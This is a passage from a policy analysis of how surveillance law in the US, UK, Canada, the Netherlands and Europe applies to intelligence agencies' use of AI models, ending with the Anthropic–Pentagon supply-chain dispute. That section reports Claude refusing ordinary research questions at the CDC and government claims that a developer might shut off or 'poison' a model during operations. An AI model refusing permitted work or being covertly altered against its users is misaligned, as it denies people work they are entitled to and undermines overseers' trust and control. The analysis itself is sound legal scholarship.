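The ruling also weakens the government's compliance figures. In a fact sheet published eight days later, the government reported that the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9% of its searches for Americans, but did not mention the court's findings. That rate can cover only recorded searches. If agents recorded 100 searches and made 99 of them properly, but also used a filter 50 times without approval, the official rate would be 99% and the true rate 66%. No public figure shows how often agents used the filters, so the real effect could be far smaller.

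By law, the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General had 180 days to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. They missed the 13 September deadline. In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had told senators that he expected to meet it. On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the opinion's release and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. The privacy group EPIC later sued for the opinion, calling the court's order the only legal document that allows the programme to continue. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed against the ruling. Officials could have met the deadline by publishing a summary instead of the opinion, though an appeal might explain why they want to wait.

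### Executive Order 12333 and its procedures

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers most intelligence collection that FISA does not, such as intercepting foreign signals outside the United States. The order lets an agency collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that its head has issued and the Attorney General has approved. It also forbids collecting foreign intelligence in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

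The Department of Defense's procedures are typical. Information counts as collected when an agency receives it, but not when it only passes through a system or when someone views it without saving or using it. Staff may keep unevaluated information about US persons for up to five years. Searches of that information must serve the mission, be as narrow as practicable and have a written justification. Staff may generally share it only with people who need it. The NSA also follows an annex for signals intelligence.

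These procedures have less force than FISA in one important respect, because the executive order does not let people sue the government over violations. FISA allows suits over certain violations, as does the Privacy Act, which covers federal files that officials can look up by a person's name.

In November 2024, the office of the Director of National Intelligence released guidance on applying the procedures to AI (Intelligence Community, 2024). Under this guidance, an agency has acquired a model if the model runs on government machines or comes on terms that the public cannot get. Acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data, even though that data includes information about many Americans. It might count if the agency could recover the data in its original form and had the authority and intention to do so. Every prompt must have an authorised purpose, even when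 an analyst uses a public chatbot.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

The interim guidance accompanied NSM-25, a memorandum by President Biden. The memorandum, cited here as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), told agencies to use powerful models while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A separate framework set the detailed limits. For example, it banned tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and issuing intelligence reports based solely on a model's output without warning the reader. It also required extra checks for "high-impact" uses.

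These limits had weaknesses. The ban on tracking a person "solely" because she protested did not apply if the agency had a second reason to track her. But the framework restricted the use of AI itself, which surveillance laws mostly do not.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced it with NSPM-11. The main differences, apart from NSPM-11's terms for suppliers and a classified annex, are listed below.

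| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Adopt AI with safeguards for rights | Make the most advanced models available without delay |
| Limits on use | Listed prohibited uses, with extra checks on high-impact ones | No censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Whose privacy it mentions | People's privacy in general | The privacy of "American citizens" |
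| Testing | Commerce Department leads voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release | Defence and intelligence officials write standard tests for national security systems |
| Who answers for misuse | Agencies, under the framework's minimum practices | Commanders and agency heads |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) prohibits agencies from developing or using AI to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The word "unauthorized" extends the prohibition slightly, to cover an analyst who has a legal tool but no approval to use it on a particular person. The ban also applies while an agency is still building a system, and it makes senior officials responsible for compliance.

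NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance does not define surveillance or restrict any form of it that the law permits. An agency may still search Section 702 data for an American if it follows the rules, and may still buy her location history from a data broker. The ban would cover more only if Congress or the courts made more surveillance unlawful. Like most presidential memorandums, NSPM-11 also includes a disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

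EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. It also objects to the phrase "American citizens", because the law also protects non-citizens, including permanent residents. The phrase is worrying because it may reflect how officials think about their duties, but it doesn't change anyone's legal rights. The memorandum tells agencies to follow existing law, and the rules under Executive Order 12333 still cover all US persons.

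Supporters emphasise the memorandum's practical benefits. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will give intelligence staff secure and reliable systems while preserving accountability. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the memorandum's calls for updated policies and more technical staff.

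Two former officials give more qualified assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads the ban as an immediate line against unlawful domestic surveillance, but says it leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides where that line falls. He wants Congress to write the ban into law, which would make it harder for a later president to remove. However, a statute that repeated the same words would still permit whatever is lawful now.

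Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz is right that both presidents wanted agencies to use more AI, but NSPM-11 made a real change by removing the prohibitions on certain uses. It is unclear whether officials have replaced those prohibitions. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. It did not require them to publish the policy, and there is no clear public sign that they issued it. The policy was meant to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require extra checks on high-impact uses, so a policy that copied them could restore part of what NSPM-11 removed.

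It is also unclear whether the older documents are still in force. NSPM-11 appeared to rescind them, but in July an Intelligence Community web page still listed both the 2024 framework and the interim guidance. Another version of the page has the same list with "AI" changed to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The framework was plainly associated with NSM-25. There is a stronger case that the interim guidance is still in force, because it mostly interprets Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it, which NSPM-11 did not change.

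Congress has legislated on the agencies' use of AI but has left most of the details to them. The law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334m* requires the Director of National Intelligence to set, and periodically review, policies for how agencies acquire, develop and use AI. According to PolicyRisk, the policies must cover documentation and audits and should, as far as possible, cover public models on classified systems. The intelligence provisions of the defence act for 2026 also addressed testing such models. In November 2026 the House and Senate were still negotiating the next defence act. Nguyen wants Congress to include the surveillance ban in a bill of this kind.

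### Do rules for records fit a model?

In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, argues that the procedures under Executive Order 12333 assume information is kept in separate records, which an agency can label, search for, send to someone and delete. Feldman says these operations make little sense for what a model has learned. Training adjusts the model's weights to better predict its data, and normally leaves no copy of a document that anyone could later find and remove.

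Feldman criticizes the part of the interim guidance that deals with modifying a model. If an agency trains a model further on information about US persons, it must follow its rules on searching, keeping and sharing that information. He believes cautious lawyers will treat the whole model as a database of everything in its training data. Agencies would then avoid training their own models and buy commercial ones, which they can't inspect as well. He proposes exempting models that pass tests showing they don't reveal personal information, so that the rules would apply to what a user sees instead of what influenced the weights.

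Feldman accepts that models sometimes memorise and repeat passages. He thinks agencies can reduce the risk by adding random noise during training, filtering the output and testing the model for leaks. But even a model that never repeats a passage may reveal what many passages have in common, such as which villages a militia avoids or which of its suppliers an American firm no longer trusts. His argument therefore describes the mismatch better than it justifies relaxing the rules. Three cases show where his argument holds.

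### A model trained on intercepted messages

Suppose the NSA trains a model on ten million intercepted messages to teach it smugglers' slang. If the messages were collected under Executive Order 12333, the agency's procedures apply. If they were collected under Section 702, FISA Court-approved procedures also apply, and under the interim guidance the agency should not proceed without coordinating with the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

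Feldman sees the greatest difficulty in the five-year limit on keeping messages. If an agency has to delete a message from the training data, the only reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. But an agency could plan for ordinary expiry. If it trained only on messages less than four years old and retired the model after a year, nothing in the model would outlast the limit. Agencies will want newer models by then anyway. Early deletion is harder to plan for. If a court found that the NSA should never have collected some of the messages, it is unclear whether the agency would have to discard the model or only the messages.

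The search rules also fit models badly. Under the guidance, the rules for searching the underlying data would apply to prompts. Read literally, this would require an analyst who asked the model to correct her spelling to justify a search of ten million messages, which would be absurd, as Feldman argues. But asking the model what a particular woman in Ohio does for a living would have the same purpose as a search, whatever happened inside the model. A rule based on the prompt's purpose would be more sensible than one that covered every prompt or none.

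An agency cannot share only part of what a model has learned. The guidance did not authorise agencies to share models trained on collected information and left each proposal for separate review. NSPM-11 directed agencies to start joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days, but did not specify whether those exchanges could include models trained on Americans' messages.

### A model that summarises intercepted messages

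The law is clearer when the model only reads messages and its weights stay the same. The messages remain in a database, where the agency can log searches, restrict access and delete old files. According to the guidance, a summary of them is not new collection if it contains only information the agency already holds. If the summary mentions an American, it is subject to the rules on keeping and sharing information about Americans. The guidance also tells agencies to explore ways to trace such information back to the model and the activity that produced it.

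Feldman accepts that using a separate database fits the existing rules better than training the model on the data, but regards it as second best because it slows the model down and training may give better results. For information about Americans, these drawbacks may be worth accepting, because staff can delete a message from a database and know it is gone.

The main uncertainty is what counts as a search. FISA defines a query of Section 702 data as using one or more terms to retrieve communications of or concerning US persons. Suppose an analyst asks, "What worries the arms dealer's American contacts?" and a program turns the question into search terms, selects the most relevant messages and gives them to the model. If an analyst's choice of an American from a menu counts as a search of that person, the same choice made by a program for the analyst should presumably count too.

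The March ruling may therefore require agencies to log what a model retrieves at each step, and to get approval before the model narrows the results to one American. But the court was reportedly considering filters that people operated, and its reasoning is secret. The stricter rules apply to search terms likely to identify a specific US person. The analyst in this example named only a foreigner, and an analyst who searched by description would name nobody. A lawyer could argue that neither analyst searched for an American, even if the model's answer was a list of Americans.

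A capable model creates another gap because it can read a great deal at once. The agency could give it all 5,000 of the dealer's messages and ask for a paragraph on each American he wrote to. The program would retrieve nothing further and use no filter, but the analyst would learn more than the agent with the menu did. Rules that apply only to retrieval would not cover this. They would work better if they also applied to requests to single out an American from messages the model had already received.

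It is also unclear whether a model can evaluate a message in the legal sense. The five-year limit applies to information the agency has not yet evaluated, and staff may keep information longer if they find it useful. If a model's judgment is enough, an agency could sort millions of messages about Americans overnight and keep far more of them permanently. The safer reading is that a person must decide, but the procedures don't state this because they were written before it needed to be specified.

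### A model that infers facts from purchased data

An agency can buy information about Americans from data brokers without a warrant. In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compares this to a police officer paying your landlord to let him into your apartment. The government answers that anyone else can buy the same data, and the Department of Defense's procedures treat information the public can buy as publicly available.

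The Supreme Court made this answer less certain in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company, partly because such records reveal so much about the person's life. The government had demanded the records in that case, and the Court did not decide whether it also needs a warrant to buy them.

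Suppose an agency buys the locations of a million phones, with no names attached. A model finds that one phone spends every night at the same house and three mornings a week at a dialysis clinic. It infers that the owner is a particular woman with kidney disease, although the broker sold neither her name nor her diagnosis. The inference could be wrong, since she might be a nurse at the clinic or drive her father there.

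An intelligence agency needs an authorised purpose before using a model to draw inferences about a US person, and it may not collect foreign intelligence in order to learn about her domestic activities. If it has a valid reason, such as evidence that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting her, its procedures for US persons and a separate policy on commercially available information govern what it does with the data. None of these rules clearly forbids the inferences themselves.

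The interim guidance comes close to addressing it. If a prompt returns information that the agency does not already hold, and someone saves or uses it, the guidance presumes that the agency has collected it. An agency could argue that it already held the woman's locations and that the model merely explained them. The better reading is that her illness is new information. The guidance exempts only answers that staff reasonably understand to consist solely of what the agency already has, and nobody there knew about the dialysis before the model inferred it. Treating the inference as collection would subject it to the usual rules on keeping and sharing information, but would not require a warrant.

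This case is also difficult for Feldman's proposal. His idea that the rules should depend on what the user sees would cover the woman's diagnosis, because the analyst sees it. But tests for memorised training data would miss it, since the model never learned about her in training. A filter for personal information might remove her name, but an agency looking for her would switch the filter off.

The coalition opposing a quick renewal of Section 702 also wants Congress to restrict purchases from data brokers, and says that AI makes it easier to reveal people's habits, associations and beliefs. Requiring a warrant for purchases would keep agencies from acquiring much of this data. It would do less about the data they already hold, from which better models may later infer new things.

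## What rules apply in the United Kingdom, Canada and Europe?

The woman whose phone locations revealed her kidney disease would have somewhat more protection in Britain. An agency there would probably need a warrant to keep and examine a million people's phone locations, even if it had bought them legally. British surveillance law, like American law, does not require separate permission to use a model on the data. The two systems differ mainly in who has to agree before an agency acts.

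### Ministers, judges and inspectors

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs interception, hacking and the use of data in bulk. An agency usually applies to a senior minister for a warrant, and the minister must consider the warrant necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is or was a senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision. Except in urgent cases, the warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to decide instead.

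The Foreign Secretary can authorise some foreign operations under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 without a judge's approval. These could include GCHQ using Mythos to break into a foreign ministry's network. The Commissioner can examine such authorisations afterwards, but after an inspection in November 2023 the Foreign Office refused to give him papers that some applications had cited. The Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), no public authority had ever denied him a document before. The new Foreign Secretary's department released the papers in September, after the Commissioner invoked his power to compel disclosure.

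IPCO, the Commissioner's office, authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, most of them for communications records, and carried out 393 inspections. Its funding for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. It has also taken on duties without extra money, including supervising how GCHQ decides whether to disclose software flaws, the British counterpart of the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

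On 26 March 2025 IPCO (2025) announced its "scope of interest" in AI. It mainly wants to know whether AI will let agencies investigate more people, and how it might change the intrusion on those people and on bystanders. The scope covers AI that helps prepare warrant applications, carry out operations, analyse the results or decide what to keep. It includes off-the-shelf products such as commercial chatbots. Inspectors now raise these questions on their visits, but IPCO has not published findings about any particular agency's model. IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, a paper by its technical advisers, offers a way to judge whether a model is the right tool for a task, but it is not the legal test or official policy.

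The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, can recommend changes but not order them. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists the bodies the committee oversees: MI5, GCHQ, the foreign intelligence service SIS and four units in the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office and the Home Office. AISI is not on the list. If a British agency used Mythos through AISI, the committee could question the agency but would have no clear authority over the institute.

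The Investigatory Powers Tribunal has more power. It can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation. To complain to it, people need some reason to suspect that an agency spied on them, but they don't need proof.

### Secret notices to companies

Section 253 of the 2016 Act allows a minister to give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists.

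In the best-known case, the press reported in early 2025 that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, and Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the law would have barred Apple from citing a notice as the reason. The government wanted to hide even the existence of Apple's legal challenge, but the tribunal's judgment of 7 April, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), allowed the basic facts to become public.

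According to a court filing reported that August, the order would reach iCloud customers anywhere in the world (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). The tribunal later dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances", Greenberg reports. The phrase does not make clear whether the government had withdrawn or replaced the order. The tribunal planned to hear a separate challenge in early 2026 on assumed facts, meaning the parties would argue about the law as if the order existed (Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*). In February 2026 the information regulator ruled that the Home Office could still refuse to confirm or deny whether it held information about a notice to Apple (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

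Such a notice could reach Anthropic or OpenAI only if they count as "telecommunications operators". According to the government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), the definitions are deliberately broad. They cover foreign companies that serve people in Britain, and services that help users create, manage or store communications, such as web-based email. An app provider counts only to the extent that it offers such a service. A hosted chatbot carries messages between a user and a server, stores them and helps to write emails, so its provider probably qualifies. A developer that only published weights for download would have a much stronger argument that it is not a telecommunications operator.

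A technical capability notice must also help the company comply with warrants. It could require a developer to keep the ability to hand over a suspect's conversations. If the developer's software worked directly on customers' computers, the notice might also require a hidden way to copy a suspect's files under a hacking warrant. But a minister probably could not use the power to demand a model's weights, or a version that does not refuse requests, for GCHQ's own analysts, because that would give the agency a tool without helping the developer carry out any warrant.

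A national security notice under section 252 would fit that demand better. It is the closest successor to the old section 94 directions. It can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence agency work more effectively, and read literally, those could include a model. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be easier to reach than a company with no British operations. The minister must judge the required steps to be necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve them. Their main purpose cannot be to do something that requires a warrant.

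No public case suggests that a minister has used the power to obtain a model, but IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that any national security notices exist. It says it is satisfied that any notice would not directly intrude on privacy. An order to supply a model could easily pass that test, because the intrusion would come later, when the agency ran the model on people's messages. Under amendments passed in 2024, both kinds of notice need renewal after two years, so a judge should at least review an old notice again.

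IPCO also objects to the word "backdoor", because an agency still needs separate authorisation before it receives any data. That requirement is a good answer to the fear that officials could read whatever they liked, but a weaker one to the fear that someone else might exploit the same capability, as the intruder in Juniper's software did.

Agencies may not need to compel a company. Under a 2018 code of practice, they were not supposed to ask telecommunications operators to hand over communications records voluntarily under exemptions in data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ had arrangements with companies that were operators in at least part of their business. The agencies argued that customers could expect such arrangements because the agencies' powers were set out in legislation, which the Commissioner called "wholly unrealistic". He found that both agencies had made an error, but accepted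 that strict compliance would be unworkable. The government then left the restriction out of the new code, which took effect in June 2025. If a chatbot company counts as an operator, it may now volunteer records of who used its service and when, and an agency may ask for them.

### Bulk datasets and training

A bulk personal dataset contains information about many people, most of them of no interest to the intelligence agencies. An agency normally needs a warrant from a minister and a Judicial Commissioner to keep one for analysis. Since October 2024, agencies have been able to use a lighter procedure if people could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy" in the data, as with a telephone directory or a collection of news articles. *Bulk personal dataset authorisations* (2024), the relevant part of the Act, lists factors such as whether people made the data public themselves,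 whether an editor controlled its publication and how widely others have already used it.

The head of the agency, or an official acting for them, authorises these datasets without a minister's approval. A Judicial Commissioner must usually approve each one, but can instead approve a whole category in advance. The agency can then add datasets in that category without returning to the Commissioner. IPCO raised concerns about how the agencies had defined some draft categories they showed it.

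The Act's list of factors does not mention what the agency will do with the data. The accompanying code, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), says this may be relevant and gives the example of building and testing machine-learning models. Data that would not normally qualify might do so if the agency used it only to develop such models. There is a case for this, because training a model on forum posts to teach it slang, without any analyst reading what a particular person wrote, is less intrusive than an investigation.

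IPCO agreed that a model's intended use is relevant but said that some uses might point towards a higher expectation of privacy. This view is better because people who post on a public forum may expect strangers to read their posts, but not expect an agency to use them to train a system that identifies anonymous authors by their style. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* complained more generally that the draft codes were too ambiguous and left too much room for arbitrary decisions.

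The code bars an agency from using data obtained under a category limited to research and development for anything else without separate authorisation. It is unclear whether this restriction also covers a model trained on the data. Suppose MI5 trains a model on two million people's posts and then uses it to investigate a suspect. The investigation draws on what the model learned from the posts, even though the posts themselves stayed in the research system. If the restriction covers only the posts, they can contribute to an investigation in which MI5 could not have used them directly under this authorisation.

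The 2024 amendments also created rules for datasets that an agency examines on someone else's computers. The agency needs a warrant from a minister and a judge to do this. But IPCO warned that auditing the searches might often be technically impossible or operationally undesirable, since agencies don't want to leave a company with a record of whom they are looking for.

### What European rules exclude, and what still binds

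The European Union's AI Act largely exempts intelligence agencies. Under Article 2(3), it does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a contractor uses them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act can apply if a police force later uses an intelligence agency's system for ordinary law enforcement. A developer that also sells its model to the public still has duties for the public version.

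The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and includes Britain, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It therefore adds little to intelligence agencies' existing obligations.

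The most important of these rules is the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and the Netherlands but not Canada. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". An authority independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent bodies must supervise the work and review it afterwards.

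The court described four stages: an agency intercepts and briefly stores communications, searches them with selectors such as email addresses, has analysts examine the results, and then keeps, uses or shares them. The intrusion grows as the process advances, so the safeguards must become stronger. Britain's earlier law breached Article 8 because no independent body had approved the interception, applications did not describe the types of selector, and staff could use selectors linked to an individual without prior internal approval. By the time of the ruling, the 2016 Act had introduced approval by a judge.

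A model makes it harder to separate searching from examining, because it can read every message to choose which ones an analyst sees, and can choose them by description instead of by address. An agency that treated this as searching could apply the weaker safeguards to something much closer to examining. It would follow the judgment more faithfully if it treated the model's instructions as selectors, described the permitted kinds in the warrant application, and required internal approval for any instruction aimed at one person. The court has not yet decided such a case.

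The European convention also protects some people whom American constitutional law generally does not. In 2023 the court held that two people living abroad could rely on Article 8 when British agencies intercepted and examined their communications in Britain.

### Canada and the Netherlands

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review national security work anywhere in the Canadian government. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) covers how agencies use AI and govern that use. As of 10 December 2025, the review was still in progress and NSIRA had published no findings. In New Zealand, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) first surveyed the rules and the public information about agencies' use of AI in *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, and promised a later report on the country's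 own agencies.

Two bodies oversee the Dutch intelligence services. The TIB decides in advance whether requests to use intrusive powers are lawful. It considered 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025. The CTIVD checks the domestic service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD) during and after their operations, and sent parliament its annual report for 2025 on 16 April 2026 (CTIVD's *Brief van de Commissie van Toezicht betreffende de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten* (2026)).

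The CTIVD's recent work has focused on the data that a model would use. Its report no. 84 examined how the two services process bulk datasets, and ministers accepted most of its recommendations in whole or in part, according to their reply, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. Report no. 85 examined how the services filter communications intercepted in bulk, and this filtering determines which messages a model could read. AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026) shows that officials were preparing the ministers' reply in August 2026.

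A temporary Dutch law has changed the balance between the two bodies since 1 July 2024. It covers investigations into countries with offensive hacking programmes, and relies more on supervision during an operation and less on approval beforehand. Under it, the CTIVD can make binding decisions, which can be appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025) is an early review of how the law is working. Continuous supervision suits AI well, but it works only if the supervisor can follow what the model is doing.

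### What an ally can supply

An agency may receive from an ally something that its own law would not let it obtain, a problem that predates AI. In 2013 a Canadian judge found that the country's security service had obtained warrants to monitor Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask foreign partners to help intercept their communications.

British law already restricts some requests of this kind. An official who asks a foreign government to intercept the communications of someone believed to be in Britain generally needs a warrant first. In 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that this requirement also applies to stored communications, though requests under mutual assistance arrangements may need a different warrant. These rules apply to requests by British officials and do not clearly cover an ally that offers the results of its own search.

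If the NSA ran a model over messages it already held and sent GCHQ a list of Britons who seemed to be helping a foreign arms dealer, GCHQ would have to follow its own rules on handling the list, but no British judge would have considered the search that produced it. IPCO has identified a similar but narrower gap. Reports from allies sometimes contain legally privileged or other confidential information that GCHQ would have to refer to a judge if it had collected it under its own warrant. GCHQ refers such material voluntarily, and the Commissioner has asked the government to put the practice into law.

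A shared model is harder to deal with than a shared report. If the NSA trained a model on intercepted messages and gave GCHQ the weights, GCHQ might have no messages to find and delete, and perhaps nothing that British law would recognise as a bulk personal dataset. The British code requires an agency to consider partners' access when it authorises a less private dataset, but this requirement covers data leaving Britain, not models coming in.

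In *Big Brother Watch*, the court held that countries must have effective guarantees against using foreign partners to get around their own law, and safeguards for examining, storing and sharing the intercepted material they receive. It found Britain's rules on receiving such material adequate. The case concerned requests for messages and data about them, but the reason for the court's rule applies equally to answers an ally gets from a model. An agency could follow the rule by treating an ally's answer as if it had run the search itself. It would need to know what the ally had asked the model, which intelligence agencies often withhold even from close partners.

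Allies may also rely more on shared results if their access to the model is not guaranteed. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026, government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. It recommends negotiated guarantees of access, domestic control over where models run, and open-weight models as a fallback. Open-weight models are weaker but improving. In a joint British and American test, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards turned off. An agency that finds this gap too large has a strong reason to ask the NSA to run the search on its behalf.

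The approvals in the table below are for surveillance and hacking, and do not depend on which model an agency uses.

| | Who approves in advance | Who reviews | Whose decisions bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Usually a minister, then a Judicial Commissioner; a minister alone for some operations abroad | IPCO, the Intelligence and Security Committee, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal when someone complains | Judicial Commissioners on warrants and notices; the tribunal on complaints |
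| Canada | A minister, then a Federal Court judge for the security service's warrants or the Intelligence Commissioner for the signals intelligence agency's main authorisations | NSIRA and a committee of parliamentarians | The Federal Court and the Intelligence Commissioner; NSIRA's reviews only recommend |
| Netherlands | Usually a minister, then the TIB | The CTIVD, during and after operations | The TIB on requests; the CTIVD on complaints and on certain operations under the temporary law, with an appeal to the Council of State |
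| European Court of Human Rights | Nobody | The court, usually after a case has been through national courts; it has no jurisdiction over Canada | The court's judgments bind the state that lost the case |

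## Can the developer limit what an agency does with its model?

A British judge can approve a warrant, or an American agency can decide that a search is lawful, without consulting the company whose model will be used. A developer that wants to limit how its model is used must write the limits into its contract, train the model to refuse some requests, or keep the model on machines the developer controls. Anthropic relied mostly on its contract. In 2026, after the company insisted on two limits, the Department of Defense tried to remove it from the department's entire supply chain.

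### Anthropic's two exclusions

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These bans did not trouble the department at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

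In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand now applied to all developers.

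Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. A supplier usually understands the quality of its product better than its customer does. His argument about surveillance was also partly about reliability, since he thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A company has no special authority on that question, although the inferences a model can draw from purchased phone locations suggest that he was right.

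Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or the department might force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

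Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract, but they never concluded one.

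The department also had two specific complaints. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If he remembers this correctly, it is the best evidence for the department's claim that Anthropic wanted a veto. The California judge described it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

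### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California it won a preliminary order that month and a final judgment on 27 August. The district court held that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet that case's statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government had first argued that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. The government dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not reach models already on the department's systems, and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned".

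The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive is irrelevant, though Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that it acted with "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. She warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review suggests that the ruling might cover even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

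The appeals court's reading of the statute is defensible, but the evidence of actual risk was weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and partly on evidence that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms. The refusals in the California record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix them. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and gave him considerable latitude on national security.

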